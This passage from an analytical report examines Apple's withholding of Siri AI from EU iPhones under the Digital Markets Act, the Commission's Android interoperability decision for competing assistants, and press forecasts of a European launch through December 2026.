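The Commission has not shown that consent and certification would keep attacks rare. Google has until February 2027 to publish draft terms for the certification, so nobody yet knows how demanding it will be. Apple complained in May that there was no sign the Commission had involved the EU's data protection board or its cybersecurity agency in the Android draft. The Commission's guide mentions meetings with Google's engineers and other companies but does not mention either body.

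Researchers could answer much of the question by giving the same model the same requests and planted attacks under each form of access, testing Siri AI alongside it, and counting how often the photo went to someone other than Anna. Neither Apple nor the Commission appears to have published such a test.

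## Talks, release and continued absence, July to December 2026

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen of the Commission spoke by video on 30 June, three weeks after Apple announced the delay. Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* quoted a Commission spokesperson describing "a constructive exchange on topics of common interest, on which the work continues".

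The statement did not mention Siri AI or any agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, inferred from the wording that the two had settled very little. The spokesperson confirmed the call on 1 July, the same day the *Financial Times* published a Commission official's complaint that Apple had offered no concrete proposal. The talks were evidently continuing, but there was no public sign that either side had changed its position.

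By mid-August the European Commission had set out its position in *EU Citizens Q&A*, a page of answers for the public to which Lefebvre (2026) pointed readers in *Siri AI en Europe*. Asked whether the DMA stopped Apple from releasing Siri AI in the EU, the Commission answers that this is "incorrect" and that Apple made "a conscious decision".

In June, Thomas Regnier said that an 18-month exemption was not an option. The written answer calls the exemption "against the law" and adds that it might have entrenched Apple's position in AI while the market was still forming.

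The answer is more accommodating about what competitors should get. It says Apple must give them "equivalent features" to those it gives Siri, subject to the user's consent. Article 6(7) says "the same" features, so "equivalent" might leave slightly more room for an intermediary such as Apple's Trusted System Agent, although a page written for the general public is weak evidence of a legal position. The Commission also promised to keep discussing "a safe and compliant solution" with Apple.

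### What Google must open on Android

The Commission's 16 July decision on Google's Android is the best guide to what that solution might look like. The Commission had opened the proceedings on 27 January and published draft measures on 27 April. It objected that Google's Gemini could work across a user's apps and respond to a voice command at any time, while competing assistants mostly could not.

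The decision covers 11 features. The table groups them by what an assistant needs to do, and the last column adds the closest equivalent in Siri AI, as Apple describes it.

| Stage | What competing assistants get on Android | Where Google may require certification | Closest part of Siri AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | A long press on the home button or navigation handle; a wake word that works with the screen off | Neither | The side button; "Hey Siri" |
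| Understanding the context | Data that apps store on the phone for sharing; the means to offer suggestions based on what the user is doing; live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Stored data and suggestions | The Spotlight index; awareness of what is on the screen |
| Acting | Tasks that apps offer to assistants; control of an app through its screen; system settings | All three | App actions |
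| Computing | Google's on-device models; the means to run other on-device models; running in the background | None | Apple's two on-device models |

With this access, ChatGPT could handle much of the request to send Anna the photo from last night's dinner. It could respond to its own wake word, search data that the user and the app developers had agreed to share, and use a messaging app's send function. Google must open eight of its own apps to such requests, including Gmail, Calendar, Messages and Phone.

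Google Photos is not one of the eight, so ChatGPT might need another way to find the picture, such as screen automation. This lets an assistant operate an app in a separate virtual window by imitating a person's taps. The user can do something else on the phone in the meantime.

Access must be free and as effective as Google's own. Google may not add unnecessary steps or require users to make a competitor the default assistant first. It must provide documentation, technical help and a chance to test. If Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, competitors must get it at the same time as Google's own services.

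These duties also cover Android phones from other manufacturers. That partly answers Apple's complaint that Samsung escapes the DMA, because assistants on Samsung phones will benefit too. But the duties fall on Google, and Samsung has no comparable duty to open its own services.

Google has until 1 August 2027 to deliver almost everything the decision requires, as part of Android 18. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. According to Wolters Kluwer, the April draft had set deadlines in early 2027. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) notes that the decision is legally binding, although the courts can review it.

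Google must publish the final terms of the certification scheme by 1 May 2027 and accept applications from that day, with a decision on each within four weeks. A company that applied immediately could have its assistant certified about two months before the Android features are due.

Independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google, but Google keeps a good deal of control. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifying bodies, can revoke certificates and chooses who hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of harmful practices. The decision does not say how strong that evidence must be, which the Wolters Kluwer article raises as a concern because Google would be judging a competitor.

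### What the decision suggests for the iPhone

The Android decision applies the same article of the DMA to the same kind of product, so although it does not bind Apple, the Commission would probably expect comparable access to Siri AI's index, its app actions and the ways of starting it.

Apple might not have to open everything on Google's list, because it must give competitors access only to the features that its own services can use. Apple has said that Siri AI works through actions that developers offer, but has not said that it can operate apps through their screens. If Siri AI can't do this, competitors would have no obvious claim to screen automation on an iPhone.

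Apple got some of what it had asked for on security in its May response. It had objected to leaving the vetting of assistants to outsiders, and the final decision gives Google a large role in vetting them. Apple now has a strong argument for similar powers on iOS, at least over the index and app actions.

One of Apple's objections, about apps with continuous access to the microphone, still applies because live microphone data is not among the five features for which Google may require certification. Competing AI services get that data on the same terms of consent and user awareness as Google's own services. Those terms might be enough, but someone who installs a dishonest assistant could still agree to them.

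The decision also leaves some room for Apple's intermediary. The Commission says it does not dictate the exact technical method. Wolters Kluwer found that several passages in the draft required Google to provide particular programming interfaces, whereas the final text describes the result that competitors must be able to achieve. Apple could argue that an agent that reliably finds and sends the right photo achieves that result.

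That flexibility makes compliance harder to check. Outside developers can test a documented interface and report a fault, but they would find it harder to show that an intermediary gives a competitor slightly worse answers than it gives Siri. The Commission also dropped a requirement to publish all of Google's regular progress reports. Google must supply a public version of its final report on each feature, but it must supply public versions of the other reports only if the Commission asks. Competitors would have good reason to want more openness from Apple if they could reach the user's data only through its software.

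Under the Android model, Google has to let certified assistants search the stored data that apps and users have agreed to share. Apple's agent would instead do the searching itself, and Apple would have to show that this was equally effective.

Apple's strongest ground for complaint is the timetable. Google can keep offering Gemini with its privileged access for just over a year after the decision. By the end of that period, competitors will have waited about 18 months since proceedings opened in January 2026, which is as long as the period the Commission refused to give Apple.

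The two cases differ in that Gemini was already on the market when the Commission began the proceedings, while Siri AI was a new product whose release Apple could control. The Commission also did not exempt Google, which has had to comply with Article 6(7) since March 2024. A specification decision does not declare Google's past conduct lawful.

In practice, though, Google launched first and will open later, which is roughly what Apple wanted to do. If the Commission treats existing products more gently than new ones, a gatekeeper has a reason to release a product and wait for instructions. Apple could not have counted on the same treatment, because the Commission might have investigated it for a breach, particularly after warning it in advance, and an investigation can end in a fine.

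A specification decision for Siri AI would remove much of this uncertainty. If the Commission opened proceedings in January 2027, it would have to finish by July. There is no public sign that Apple has asked for them or that the Commission plans to open them.

### iOS 27 arrives

Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September. European iPhones, both new and old, received the update without Siri AI. Three weeks later, Aymeric compared buyers of the iPhone 18 Pro in Europe to people looking at an empty shop window.

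Schwuchow (2026) wrote in October, in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, that the version Apple had released elsewhere was still a beta, even in English, and expected the final version in spring 2027. Millions of people outside the EU could already use the beta.

Unfinished software cannot explain the restriction on iPhones. Siri AI already worked in French on European Macs, and iPhone owners in Ireland could have used the English version that Apple had released in the United States. Some commentators nevertheless thought unfinished software was the real reason for the delay. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) called Apple's legal explanation a pretext and suggested that Siri AI probably wasn't ready, since even the beta lacked many languages.

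For the same reason, a language expansion due on 26 October could not by itself bring Siri AI to European iPhones. A week later, mobiFlip was still discussing when Siri AI might arrive there.

mobiFlip's other argument is stronger. It says Apple could have offered Siri AI in the EU without certain extras, as Google does with Gemini, and Apple would then have had less to share with competitors.

### Gurman's forecast

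Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, discussed the delay in his newsletter on 4 October. Other publications quickly published a launch date based on his remarks, sometimes without distinguishing what he had reported from what he expected.

Gurman wrote that Apple was still discussing with the EU how Siri AI could meet its rules, according to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026). Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026) described the negotiations as stalling. Neither article mentions an internal Apple launch date or a solution that the two sides were close to accepting.

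Gurman did not expect Siri AI to reach the EU before 2027 and thought the wait could be much longer. According to van Genabith, Gurman considered a delay of about five months the best case and compared it to that of Apple Intelligence, which reached European iPhones five months after its American release.

Five months after the release of iOS 27 is 14 February 2027. Aymeric applied the same gap and arrived at spring 2027. The wait in van Genabith's headline was at least five more months from early October, which would mean early March at the earliest. The estimates differ mostly because they count from different dates.

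| Assumption | Earliest date |
|---|---|
| Five months after the release on 14 September | Mid-February 2027 |
| Five months after the newsletter of 4 October | Early March 2027 |
| Launch with iOS 27.5, Schwuchow's guess | Spring 2027 |
| Apple starts 18 months of work on competitors' access in December 2026 and finishes before launching | June 2028 |

Schwuchow based his guess on the release of Apple Intelligence in the EU with iOS 18.4. He thought Apple might add Europe when the final version of Siri AI was ready. That timing would be convenient for Apple but would not solve the legal problem.

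The comparison with Apple Intelligence does not account for the information in the last row. In June, Apple said no engineers were working on access for competitors and that introducing its agent would take 18 months. If both statements still held in December and the Commission still insisted on equal access from the first day, Siri AI could not launch in full before mid-2028.

A launch in early 2027 would need something to change. Apple might have started the engineering since June or found a simpler design. It might release only the functions that competitors can already match, or the Commission might accept staged deadlines like those it gave Google. Nothing that Apple or the Commission has announced makes a particular month likely.

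### Is the delay a pressure tactic?

Gurman also suggested that Apple hoped frustrated customers would push the Commission to change its position. Van Genabith used the word "blackmail" in his headline, but he wrote in the article that this was Gurman's assessment and that Apple had not confirmed it.

Nicolas (2026) had already raised this idea in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* on 9 June, the day after Apple's announcement. He found the way Apple communicated the delay more remarkable than the delay itself, and described an unusually sharp press release in which Apple tried to establish early on who was to blame.

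Apple's conduct fits that reading. It had asked for the repeal of the DMA nine months before. It blamed the law during its biggest presentation of the year, though it could have explained a legal problem more quietly, and it withheld simple functions along with the ones that need deep access to other apps. Hundreds of Europeans then wrote to Brussels to complain.

The legal problem was real, however, and the Android decision shows how much access the Commission demands for competing assistants. Greg Joswiak denied in June that Apple was being punitive. Apple also has reason to want Siri AI on European iPhones, since every month without it gives owners more time to get used to ChatGPT or Gemini.

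The two explanations are compatible. Apple may have withheld Siri AI because it disliked the terms of sharing, and then used its customers' disappointment to argue for better ones. Its public conduct is fairly good evidence that it used the disappointment this way, but much weaker evidence that it would have been ready to launch on the Commission's terms and held back only to cause frustration.

If Apple's aim was to apply pressure, it had achieved little on Siri AI by the autumn. Aymeric thought the gamble was slow to produce results. The Commission softened its Android rules in July, but it had spent months discussing them with Google and had consulted other companies. There is no evidence that complaints from iPhone owners influenced the change.

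### Softer words and a missing device

Apple changed its tone on 13 October, when it presented a group of home products. A note in its German material said it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward, according to Schwuchow.

In June Apple said that regulators "did not accept any of Apple's proposed solutions", and Craig Federighi accused them of refusing to engage constructively. By October Apple was describing the talks as constructive. The new statement contains no date, proposal or concession, so it is better evidence of a calmer negotiation than of an approaching launch. It also came only eight days after Heute described the talks as stalling.

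On the same day, Apple left the EU out of the launch of HomeView, a tablet with a speaker for use around the home. In the small print, Apple said only that it was not offering the device in the EU. Schwuchow connected HomeView's absence to Siri AI, which was central to Apple's American marketing that day, and wrote that it was unclear whether the device would ever reach the EU.

The connection is plausible, but the legal reason is not obvious, because iOS and iPadOS are the only Apple operating systems the Commission has designated. HomeView might depend on an iPhone with Siri AI, as the Apple Watch does. Apple might also have seen little point in selling the device in Europe without the assistant it was built around.

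HomeView's absence makes the dispute more harmful to both Apple and European customers. The features Apple had previously withheld were software, which it can switch on later for people who already own the hardware. HomeView is a whole product, so Apple loses sales by keeping it off the market, and Europeans cannot buy any version of it.

### Sales and users

Reuters reported in July that Europe had provided nearly 27% of Apple's sales in its last financial year, or about $111 billion. That figure is too broad to measure what the delay might cost, because Apple's European segment also includes India, the Middle East and Africa, and the company does not report EU sales separately.

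The figure is also too old, because it covers a financial year that ended in September 2025, about 12 months before iOS 27 came out. Apple's results for the last three months of 2026 will be the first to cover a full quarter in which Americans had Siri AI on their iPhones and Europeans did not. Even then, a change in the European total could have other causes, such as prices, exchange rates or demand for the iPhone 18.

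A better test would compare iPhone sales in EU countries with sales in a similar market outside the DMA, such as Britain, before and after September. It would also help to know whether iPhone owners in the EU use ChatGPT and Gemini more than those in Britain do.

According to the Commission, about 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android devices, so iPhone owners make up no more than about 40%. The delay affects only some of them, since older iPhones cannot run Apple Intelligence.

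The gap between Android and iPhone users in the EU could widen from August 2027, when Android users should be able to choose among several assistants that can search their data and act in their apps. If Apple is still withholding Siri AI by then, iPhone owners will have neither Apple's new assistant nor a competitor with the same access to their data and apps. That would put commercial pressure on Apple and political pressure on the Commission.

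### The position in December

The signals became slightly more hopeful in the autumn. On 2 November, mobiFlip described the situation in the EU as apparently "optimistic" in a headline. No launch announcement followed in the next five weeks.

On 8 December, Rhein-Zeitung's *Apple-Chef* (2026) quoted John Ternus, Cook's successor as Apple's chief executive, as saying that Apple wanted to make the new Siri available to everyone but would stand by its principles. In June, Apple had cited the protection of personal data to justify refusing other companies' assistants direct access. If Ternus meant the same principle, a launch still depends on whether the Commission will accept an intermediary or a certification scheme, and on whether Apple will have it ready from the first day.

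Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU on that date, 12 weeks after its release elsewhere, and Apple had not announced an EU release date.
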